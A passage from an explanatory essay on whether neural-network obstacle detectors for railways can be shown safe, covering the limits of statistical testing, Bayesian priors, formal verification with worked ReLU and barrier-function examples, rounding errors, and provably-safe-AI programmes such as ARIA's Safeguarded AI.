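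Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes the true distribution is known. They then challenge other researchers with a set of points in two dimensions that belong to two classes, where nobody knows how the points arose. The researchers must say what assumptions would allow a safety argument for a classifier, and how an assessor could check those assumptions in practice. This problem has only two dimensions, whereas an image has thousands. If nobody can solve it, Braband and Schäbe argue, at least some kinds of AI are unusable for safety.

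### Limits that predate neural networks

Butler and Finelli, specialists in aircraft software at NASA, reached similar conclusions in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. One copy would have to run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, to produce a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take an average of 114 years.

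They also examined testing faster than real time, which helps for systems that rarely receive an input. If a system has to respond once a month and testing one response takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. The obstacle detector falls between these two cases because its camera runs constantly but obstacles are rare. Staging obstacles skips the wait between them, though staging each one takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

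Another way to save time would be to extrapolate from past improvement. Engineers test a program, correct each fault they find and plot how the failure rate falls. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing six faults reduced the failure probability from 98% to below 0.1% per input. But if the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining can make correct answers wrong.

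Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the last faults take so long to find. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones left are those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also argue that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it work for t hours without failure should give it even odds of working for another t hours. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion hours without failure. A good record of the development method adds only limited confidence. If a company has used a method n times and succeeded every time, the same reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. After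 ten successes, there is still one chance in twelve that the next product falls short.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Simulated and rare situations

Simulation allows many trials to run at once. A thousand computers, each simulating a train in real time, would complete 3 million hours in about four months. The 3/n rule would then give an upper bound on the network's error probability in simulation, but the maker would still have to show that the network errs as often there as on a real line. For example, if simulated snow looks cleaner than real snow, the network may pass in simulation and fail outdoors.

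Shubinsky and colleagues see practical obstacles because engineers need a detailed description of the train control system and evidence that the model matches it, and must repeat much of this work whenever the system changes. Braband and Schäbe are more optimistic, but they warn that repeatedly sampling the same thousand recordings makes the test bigger without adding new situations. Recombining parts of recordings, such as putting a person from one scene into another, can add some if the combinations are realistic.

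Rare-event sampling, also known as importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of simulated trials needed. The tester generates dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and corrects for this afterwards. If people crouch beside cabinets in one approach out of 100,000 but in one test out of ten, each miss in such a test counts as a ten-thousandth of a miss. But the correction requires the real frequency. If people actually crouch there ten times as often as assumed, the estimate of this risk is ten times too low. And if nobody has thought of the situation, the simulator may never generate it.

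*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes drawing test cases at random from a statistical model of the operating domain. The cases can represent the domain only as well as that model does. The paper also gives a formula for the number of cases needed. If the network's true error probability is about half the limit, and the test has to distinguish the two at 95% confidence, the number is roughly 7.7 divided by the limit, or 77 cases for a limit of 0.1 and 77,000 for 0.0001. These figures are higher than those from the 3/n rule because this test allows a few errors.

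### Credit for earlier evidence

The calculations so far use only the test results as evidence that the network is safe. An assessor who has read the development records and seen similar systems succeed has some reason for confidence before the test starts. Bayesian statistics lets the assessor express that confidence as a probability and update it with the test results.

A complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates is difficult to justify. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor only has to justify a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³, an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The method then searches all the distributions consistent with this statement for the one that makes the test results least reassuring.

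For a test without failures, the result that Salako and Muhammad derive comes down to a short formula. Suppose the assessor has confidence a that the failure rate is below some target ε, and wants confidence c that it is below a weaker limit b. The number of failure-free hours is about:

t ≈ [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(a/(1 − a))] / (b − ε)

If the limit b is one failure in a million hours and the target ε is ten times stricter, an assessor who starts with 50% confidence in the target needs about 3.3 million hours of failure-free testing to reach 95% confidence in the limit. This is slightly more than an assessor with no prior evidence would need. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 830,000 hours, or about a year on 100 trains, and one who starts with 95% needs no testing.

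The method can therefore cut testing to a feasible level, but only for an assessor who was already nearly convinced of the system's safety, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same objection. In their example, an assessor who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing has to believe the chance is roughly 50% before testing starts. In an illustration by Salako and Muhammad, the assessor begins with 90% confidence that a vehicle's safety monitor errs in no more than about one decision in nine billion. It is hard to think of evidence about a trained component that would justify such a belief.

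For conventional software, the assessor can sometimes assign part of the prior probability to the program having no faults, because a short, simple program may be fault-free. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for self-driving vehicles, because their machine learning is imperfect. The developers' own analyses also deserve some caution. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that intensive and expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong.

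After a monitor makes an error in operation, a cautious assessor can end up more confident with a crude record of the error than with a detailed one. Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who knows only that an error occurred with one who also knows whether the monitor missed a danger or intervened unnecessarily. Both begin by assuming only that the total error probability can't be zero. The less informed assessor can regain confidence after enough further error-free decisions, but the better informed one never can, because the worst-case distribution treats an error of that type as practically impossible in a good monitor. If the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of error separately, the better informed assessor can regain confidence too.

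### Certificates for black boxes

Recent proposals would turn such statistics into a formal certificate. *CORE-RL* offers the simplest guarantee. A tester runs an AI controller through many complete episodes and calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure probability. The stated confidence holds for any number of episodes, provided they are independent and come from the same conditions. For 1,000 episodes without a failure, the 95% bound is about 0.3%, so the method requires about as much testing as the 3/n rule.

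Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a much more ambitious approach. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the disturbances that the certificate has to cover, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. The developer would then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to check the network without looking inside it. For a given image, RoMA creates many slightly disturbed versions and records the network's score for the highest-scoring wrong answer in each. It checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, transforms them if they don't, and calculates the probability that a wrong answer would win. gRoMA averages the results over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

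Levy and Perl illustrate this with an automatic emergency brake and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They call it a proof of concept and report no certificate for a real brake. They say that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance for 99% confidence, but they don't state it. For a margin of 10⁻⁹, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

Testing as many images as Hoeffding's inequality requires would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. The ordinary rule for error-free trials requires 4.6 billion trials for the same confidence, because it accounts for errors being rare and Hoeffding's inequality does not.

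RoMA needs fewer trials because it assumes the bell curve holds far beyond the observed scores. The same assumption made the two-class example of only theoretical interest. In a comparison on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1%. That is good for a black-box method, but an error of even a hundredth of a percentage point would be 100,000 times the target. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can overlook a narrow, catastrophic weakness. A more basic gap is that gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so if the network misses the crouching worker in the original image, the calculation leaves that image out.

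### The levels within reach

If only half of the permitted failure rate is allocated to the network, as in Braband and Schäbe's example, all the test lengths double. SIL 1 then requires 600,000 failure-free hours, or about eight months of continuous running on 100 trains. An operator could do this, so testing alone can support SIL 1 if the test conditions are representative.

Demonstrating SIL 2 by testing, the level that Shubinsky and colleagues consider typical for automatic train operation, would take 100 trains nearly seven years. Retraining the network during that time would mean starting again. A very large fleet might complete the test, and well-founded prior confidence could shorten it, but few makers could plan a product around it. SIL 3 would take the same 100 trains almost 70 years, and SIL 4 almost 700.

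A function with a limit per demand would need much less testing. SIL 4 would require 60,000 error-free demands, even with the half share. But the maker would also have to show, with evidence from outside the test, that the staged emergencies include the right proportion of dangers that make up only one emergency in 20,000.

Braband and Schäbe likewise expect tests and operating experience to be enough only for low levels such as SIL 1. They think higher levels will usually require an analytical proof, as for computer architectures and data transmission. In those fields, such proofs succeeded only once engineers had a suitable model. Braband and Schäbe expect analytical proofs to be easier for data with a known physical structure, such as some sensor readings, and for learning methods that are simpler to explain than neural networks.

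Proving a program correct for some inputs can also reduce the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates this reduction for ordinary programs with a target of 10⁻⁹. Testing alone requires 3 billion error-free runs. If a mathematical proof covers 99.9% of the expected inputs, 3 million error-free runs on the remaining 0.1% are enough. To do the same for the obstacle detector, engineers would need a proof about the trained network itself and a precise statement of what it should output for the inputs the proof covers.

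## How formal verification of a neural network works

A trained network is a long formula with fixed numbers, so engineers can reason about its output for a whole range of inputs at once, much as one can show that x² is never negative without trying every x. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, notes that a network follows a precise sequence of instructions, so formal verification applies to it in principle, even though training produced the instructions. In practice, the claim must also be worth proving, and a computer must be able to finish the proof.

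### The claim and the possible results

The claim has two parts. The precondition states which inputs the claim covers, and the postcondition states what the output must then satisfy:

for every input x that meets the precondition, the output f(x) meets the postcondition

A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the claim. If it finds one, the engineers can confirm it by running the network on that input. Often the verifier does neither, because it runs out of time or its approximation is too coarse, and the claim remains undecided.

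Two small networks in Bollig's notes, each with two inputs and three units, show why a search of this kind can find more than a few tests can. One computes exactly the larger of its two inputs, which anyone can confirm from its weights. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it looks like a slightly inaccurate copy of the first network.

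For the input (100, 0), this network returns 107.9, so an engineer would be wrong to claim that its output is within 1 of the larger input for all inputs between 0 and 100. One of the network's units switches off when the first input is more than about eleven times the second, and none of the three tests uses an input from that region.

### A network that can be checked by hand

Most verifiers work best on networks made of ReLU units. Such a unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive. Otherwise it returns zero. Here is a network with two of them:

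h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The precondition is that x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1. The postcondition is that y is at most 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, in which the verifier passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 3. This doesn't show whether y can exceed 2.5, because the true maximum may be lower than 3. The bound is too high because the two upper limits can't occur together. h₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1, while h₂ reaches 1 only if x₂ is 0, and the ranges don't record this connection.

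Case splitting restores it by treating the second unit's on and off states separately. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit is on and y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ is less than x₂, the second unit is off and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. These are the only cases, so y never exceeds 2 for any of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

Within each case, every formula is linear, so a standard method called linear programming finds the largest possible y and the inputs that produce it. If the engineers had claimed that y is at most 1.9, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y is 2.

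A verifier can sometimes avoid the split by drawing a straight line above the bend in a unit. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₂ is never more than (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. This gives:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5

That is just enough to prove the claim. It would not prove that y is at most 2.4, although this is true, so the verifier would have to split to prove it.

### Why the cases multiply

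*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses the fact that a ReLU network becomes a single linear formula once it is known which units are on or off. Each undecided unit doubles the number of possible on/off patterns. Ten undecided units give 1,024 patterns, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

Good bounds reduce the number of units that need a split. In the worked network, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first unit is always on and only the second needs a split. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes the most effective current tools as a combination of bounds and splitting. Such a tool calculates linear bounds for the whole network. If they are too loose to prove the claim, it splits one undecided unit and calculates tighter bounds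 for each branch. It can drop a branch as soon as the bounds prove the claim there. SMT solvers, an older family of tools, combine logical reasoning about cases with arithmetic on the quantities in each case.

None of this removes the worst case. Manino and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but proving that none exists may require working through an enormous number of cases.

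The difficulty of verification depends on how many units remain undecided, which depends on both the network and the precondition. Most units stay on or off if the precondition lets the inputs vary only slightly, but almost any unit may switch if the inputs can vary over the whole operating domain. A large network with a narrow precondition can therefore be easier to verify than a small network with a wide one.

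### The ACAS Xu networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for every encounter in advance, which produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, even a horizontal table reduced by a factor of about 180 needs more than two gigabytes, too much for ordinary flight computers. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory.

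Katz and colleagues examined 45 such networks in 2017 with Reluplex, an SMT solver that extends the simplex method of linear programming to ReLU units. Each network had 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs described the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs scored the possible advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn left or right.

The solver Reluplex checked ten properties that the networks' advice should have. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks, in about eleven minutes each on average. Proving that a network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away took about 50 hours for a single network. Reluplex found counterexamples to two properties and ran out of time on another.

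This was a large step in 2017 because it showed that a computer could prove something useful about a network that engineers might install. But the ten properties cover only selected situations, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give different advice from the table in many others.

### Proofs around a single image

Because of the grounding problem, nobody can write comparable properties for a picture of a person on the track. What engineers can write down is that small changes to a picture should not change the answer. If c is a test image and ε is the largest permitted change in any pixel, the claim is:

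if every pixel of x differs from c by at most ε, then the network puts x in the same class as c

Verifiers can prove this property, adversarial robustness, on larger networks than any other property. Since 2020, developers have compared their tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Manino and colleagues cite its results as evidence that the best tools can prove robustness for networks with more than a million units, but say that going beyond a few million remains a challenge. A million units is more than three thousand times the 300 in an ACAS Xu network, but a robustness proof covers only the immediate surroundings of one picture, while an ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of encounters between aircraft.

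This also explains why published limits seem to contradict each other, since a node count means little unless the precondition is also given. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier Marabou can handle up to 68 million nodes. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) calls all existing verifiers tractable only for relatively small networks.

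For a grey image of ten by ten pixels with 256 shades, changing each pixel by at most one shade gives up to 3¹⁰⁰ variants, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The proof covers all of these, which is more than any tester could run. But they make up only about one in 10¹⁹³ of all images of that size.

The proof also uses the network's answer for c as its reference. If the network misses the track worker crouching beside the grey cabinet, it may also miss him in every slightly altered version of the image, and the verifier will then correctly confirm that the network is robust. Engineers can fix this by requiring the class "person" instead of "the same class as c". They still need a separate proof for each test image, because an image of a second worker in a different posture lies far outside the range of alterations covered by the first proof.

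The image changes that matter on a railway are rarely small adjustments to each pixel. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US workshop report, names rain, fog and man-made alterations to the scene as the practical disturbances. It also says that formal verification often can't handle semantic properties because they typically have no formula. To verify a network's behaviour in fog, for example, a verifier needs a formula for how fog changes each pixel, not just a description in words.

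### Checking every input

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* avoids the case explosion by running the network on every input in a finite set. The engineers work with two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, one for turning and one for climbing or descending, and already have the complete table of correct advice for each. They train networks to reproduce the tables, compare every answer with the correct one, and use a small correction table to store the inputs where the two differ. In operation, a program looks in the correction table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

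| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The sweep covers about 2.2 million inputs for turning and 36.5 million for climbing and descending, of which roughly 7,500 and 800,000, respectively, go into the correction tables. By construction, the combined system then agrees with the original table on every listed input. This holds even if the network is badly trained, although its correction table would be larger. Overfitting, usually a concern, is desirable here. The engineers want the network to memorise its training data because the guarantee covers exactly those inputs.

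The guarantee does not cover inputs that fall between the listed ones. For turning, the grid has 41 values for each angle, so neighbouring values are about nine degrees apart on average. The program rounds every real encounter to the nearest grid point, while the original system interpolates between neighbouring entries. The two can therefore give different advice even though they agree at every grid point. An earlier version of the method proved agreement throughout 304,000 boxes of inputs, but it held the speeds of both aircraft constant and covered only one value of the time to closest approach.

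The newer turning system is also simplified, since both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A similarly fine grid for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, which a computer could still handle. A grid for camera images would have too many points, and there is no table of correct answers to compare the obstacle detector's outputs with.

### Proofs about the controller and the machine together

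Even a perfect proof about single outputs may provide little evidence that a system will avoid accidents, because each output affects the next input. When a controller sets a train's speed, it changes how far the train will be from an obstacle a second later. A closed-loop proof covers this whole cycle of measuring, deciding and moving.

One way to build such a proof is to calculate all states the train could be in after one step, then all states it could reach from there, and so on. Sirman and colleagues note that tools that do this, such as NNV and VeriSig 2.0, have to approximate each set of states. The errors accumulate, so the proof holds only for a limited time.

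Another way is to find a condition that is true at the start and that no step can make false. For a train with an obstacle ahead, it could be:

B = d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the deceleration that the brakes can always achieve. The term v²/(2b) is the braking distance, which is 450 metres at 30 metres per second with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. While B is positive, the controller may accelerate or coast. When B reaches zero, it has to brake. During braking, d and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays at zero and the train stops just before the obstacle. A real system would need extra distance for the time between two decisions.

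Henzinger and colleagues define such a function B, called a barrier function, by three requirements. It must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the system must never move from a state where B is at least zero to one where it is negative. These requirements rule out a crash however long the journey lasts. The network then only has to choose "brake" whenever B is at or near zero, which a verifier can check as an ordinary precondition and postcondition.

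Each additional quantity needed to describe the system makes a barrier function harder to find and check. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of checking the function on a grid. With 100 steps per quantity, the grid has 10,000 points for the train's two quantities and a trillion for six.

A robustness proof for an image covers the step from pixels to a class and doesn't include brakes or distances. The closed-loop proof for the train includes both, but it starts from the number d. If the detector misses the obstacle, the system has no correct value for d, and the theorem doesn't apply. The closed-loop studies described below also start from quantities that a sensor or a laboratory has already measured.

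### A drug dose that stays below the limit

Sirman and colleagues apply the idea to vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high and fails to cure the infection if it stays too low. Their network receives this concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose every twelve hours. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They trained it on data from 50 simulated patients treated by a rule-based controller.

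The proof has a part about the network and a part about the body. For the network, the claim is:

current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit

In the model of the body, a dose raises the concentration to a peak, and then the concentration falls. The peak is proportional to the dose, so the claim is linear in the network's output. Marabou requires a linear claim because it can't handle general curves. Marabou proves the claim for every concentration up to the limit, every age from 18 to 89, every weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, and given ranges for the other two inputs.

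The part about the body is a proof by induction in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs written by people. Suppose the concentration has stayed below the limit until the next dose is due. If the interval between doses is long enough, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their contribution can only fall. The claim about the network implies that the new dose adds no more than the room left below the limit. The concentration therefore stays below the limit until the following dose. The same argument applies to each later dose, so the theorem holds for any number of doses.

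The theorem holds only for a simplified model that treats the patient's body as a single container. It rules out overdoses but not underdoses, so a network that gives hardly any drug can satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate how well their network treats infections. The formula for the total concentration adds up the controller's doses but leaves out any drug that was in the blood at the start. The argument would still work with that drug included, because its concentration also declines, but the theorem as written doesn't cover it.

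The connection between the two parts is also a weak point. Vehicle, the software that connects them, passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an assumption, without a certificate that Rocq could check. A bug in Marabou could therefore invalidate a proof that Rocq has accepted.

### A highway car that failed its proof

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a car that follows another in a single lane. They first described the cars in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They then proved the safety of a control envelope rather than of one particular controller. A control envelope is a rule that permits every action that leaves enough room to stop.

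Suppose the car drives at 30 metres per second, the one in front drives at 20, and both can brake at 5 metres per second squared. They need 90 and 40 metres to stop, so the gap must exceed 50 metres plus a car length. If the controller decides once a second, the car behind may travel another 30 metres before it starts to brake. It may therefore coast only if the gap exceeds 80 metres plus a car length. The proof covers any values of these quantities and journeys of any length, and the software KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check the main part of the proof.

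The network can output brake, coast or accelerate. Prebet and colleagues used a verifier called NCubeV to look for situations where stopping was still possible but the network's output was outside the envelope. Both of the networks they trained failed this check.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
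| Simulated crashes, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes, car in front brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The crashes came from simulations started at a representative point in each region. The columns aren't directly comparable because the first analysis covered two cars and the second up to five.

The first network's training had rarely included hard-braking cars, and in a separate test with such cars it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. For the second network, Prebet and colleagues gave the other cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 units to make verification easier. It completed 1,000 test runs with braking cars without a crash. By the 3/n rule, this shows with 95% confidence that it crashes in at most 0.3% of such runs. But the verifier found thousands of starting points that lead to a crash.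 The two results are compatible because the test drew its starting points at random, while the verifier searched for bad ones, which made the proof attempt better at finding faults.

The study also exposed disagreements between the written specification and the simulator. In the simulator's original setting, the action "brake" lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 whose target dropped from 20 to 15 would accelerate. The proof, though mathematically correct, would not have shown that a network trained in that setting was safe. In 221 of the simulated crashes, even full braking didn't prevent the collision, which should be impossible under the theorem. The cause was the simulator's coarse time steps. With finer steps, braking prevented these crashes, but the network's own choice still led to a crash in almost all of them.

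### A small network behind a large one

Robots increasingly use foundation models, very large networks trained on general data, to interpret images and spoken or written instructions. No verifier can prove much about such a model as a whole. Corsi and colleagues divide the robot's control between two networks to avoid needing a proof about the whole large model. The large network processes the camera image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, receives this list together with readings from simple safety sensors and determines the robot's movement.

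The verifier examines only the small network. A typical claim is that the robot doesn't move forward if the distance sensor shows an obstacle close ahead. The claim must hold for every possible list of numbers from the large network, so it remains true even if that network misinterprets an instruction or detects an object that isn't there. This gets around the large network's size, because the proof assumes nothing about what that network has learned.

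In three simulated environments, the method certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's possible inputs as safe. It took 23 seconds in the simplest case and about 55 minutes in the longest. For the remaining inputs, a conventional check replaces unsafe movements during operation.

The certificates are weaker than the proofs for the worked network. The tool, ε-ProVe, judges regions of input from sampled points, 3,500 in most of the experiments. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. That limit is a share of volume, so a robot that spends much of its time in a small unsafe part of the certified region can break the rule far more than 0.5% of the time. Corsi and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the volume by the greatest concentration of the robot's activity at any point, which someone has to measure or estimate.

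They also tested the method on a real wheeled robot indoors. The verifier certified 77.1% of the inputs, at a lower confidence of 97.6%. In 18 runs with the additional check, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs and never collided. Without the check, it collided in 27.8% of runs. Eighteen runs without a collision show only that the true collision rate is below about 15%, so most of the assurance has to come from the proof and the check.

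Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their claims cover only what the safety sensors can measure, such as distance and position. On a train, this approach might protect against a large object that a distance sensor detects reliably. It wouldn't help where the sensor detects something but it's hard to tell whether it is a person, a signal post or a plastic bag.

### Rounding errors

A final difficulty for all these methods is that most verifiers model a network's calculations with real numbers, while computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. With four digits, for example, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The result therefore depends on the order of addition, which varies between chips and software libraries.

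Manino and colleagues show how this can break a proof with a single formula, the SoftSign function, which often replaces the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that takes longer to compute:

SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|)

A short proof shows that, over the real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result. This isn't always true of the program, which uses the usual 32-bit numbers. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994.

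The difference is often harmless. In the worked network, the true maximum of y is 2, so rounding errors don't threaten the claim that y is at most 2.5. The claim that y is at most 2 has no such margin. Rounding errors can also build up over millions of operations, and even a small error can change a classifier's answer when two classes have almost equal scores. Manino and colleagues report that the differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce. Engineers can allow for these errors by proving a stricter claim than they need, but they then have to show that the errors stay within the margin.

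The sweep in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* avoids part of the problem because it runs the actual network, rounding included. This helps only if the flight computer calculates the same values as the workstation that ran the sweep.

The most direct solution is to verify the finished program, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 small programs in the language C, from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 weights. They knew the right verdict for each program because they had built it to be safe or unsafe, or had established the answer independently. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs and the wrong one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They reached no verdict on the rest. The tools also couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. They have improved over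 the years, though not steadily, but engineers can still rarely get a proof that covers both a large network and the rounding in its program.

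## Whether a formal proof can replace the proof of safety

Suppose verifiers could prove any true claim about any neural network within an hour, even when rounding errors are taken into account. If the maker of the obstacle detector wrote down a claim, obtained a formal proof of it and submitted that proof instead of a safety case, should the assessor accept it? People debated this question for conventional programs long before anyone trained a neural network to detect obstacles on a railway line.

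### The case for replacement

A proof would take an hour, whereas test running at SIL 4 would take 100 trains 340 years. A proof also covers rare situations as fully as common ones, so nobody has to estimate how often they occur, for example how often people crouch beside cabinets. Retraining is less of a setback too, because engineers can run the verifier again on the new weights.

Tests have missed bugs even where they are easy to run. *VeriBench* (2026), a set of 884 tasks in which AI agents turn Python programs into programs with proofs, describes how this happened with the test collections that researchers use to grade AI-written code. HumanEval needed a stricter successor and SWE-bench needed two, and each new version exposed bugs that the previous one had missed.

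A proof also reduces the number of people an assessor has to trust. The reader of a safety case relies on the honesty and competence of its writers. In a proof assistant such as Rocq, a small component called the kernel checks every step, so it does not matter who found the proof or whether they meant to deceive. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant of that name, lists independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. An assessor who doubts one kernel can run the same proof through several of them or write another.

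*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a plan for controlling very powerful AI, based on the argument that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false. Software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware would run only software that has one. Society would agree on the safety standards, much as it does for medicines, and the hardware would enforce them.

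Tegmark and Omohundro think the programs that people finally install will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks look too messy to verify. In their plan, AI would discover an algorithm, write it as an ordinary program and prove the program correct. People, with help from AI, would still write the specification. For the obstacle detector, somebody would have to turn the trained network into a readable program for recognising people, and then define "recognising people" in terms of pixels.

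*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a more general framework with three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

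For the train, the world model would describe how it moves and brakes, and where and how often people get onto the track. The specification might be that the train hits a person less than once in 100 million hours. The guarantee can be a probability, so the framework allows tolerable failure rates like those of the SILs. Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each part on a scale, so a team can combine a strong verifier with a modest world model, for example.

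This is close to a safety case written in mathematics. If the world model and the specification were both complete and correct, a conventional safety case would add little. The disagreement is about how anyone could know that they are complete and correct.

### What became of the programmes

ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative research, turned the framework into a programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

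In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls machinery or other physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections such as those between parts of a power grid.

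Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, has since succeeded him as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, she adds a political reason for the change, namely that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The change of course doesn't refute the original idea, because none of the reasons for it is a failed proof. But it postpones the demonstration that would matter most to a railway, a controller whose guarantee extends to heavy machinery. The earlier cyber-physical projects continue to their planned end, and Ammann still names transport and medical devices as later goals. The 2026 funding call also has a separate track for adversarial evaluation, so even the programme's supporters want somebody to attack a system after its makers have proved it correct.

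Tegmark's later work includes a benchmark for AI-written programs with proofs. This is progress on producing proofs in quantity, which his plan requires, but the benchmark provides the specification for each problem.

### What a formal proof takes as given

The train's barrier function B, the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, is a good test case because its mathematics is simple. Suppose the maker has correctly proved that the train's program never lets B fall below zero. The train can still kill someone in at least six ways, and a proof of safety has to deal with all of them.

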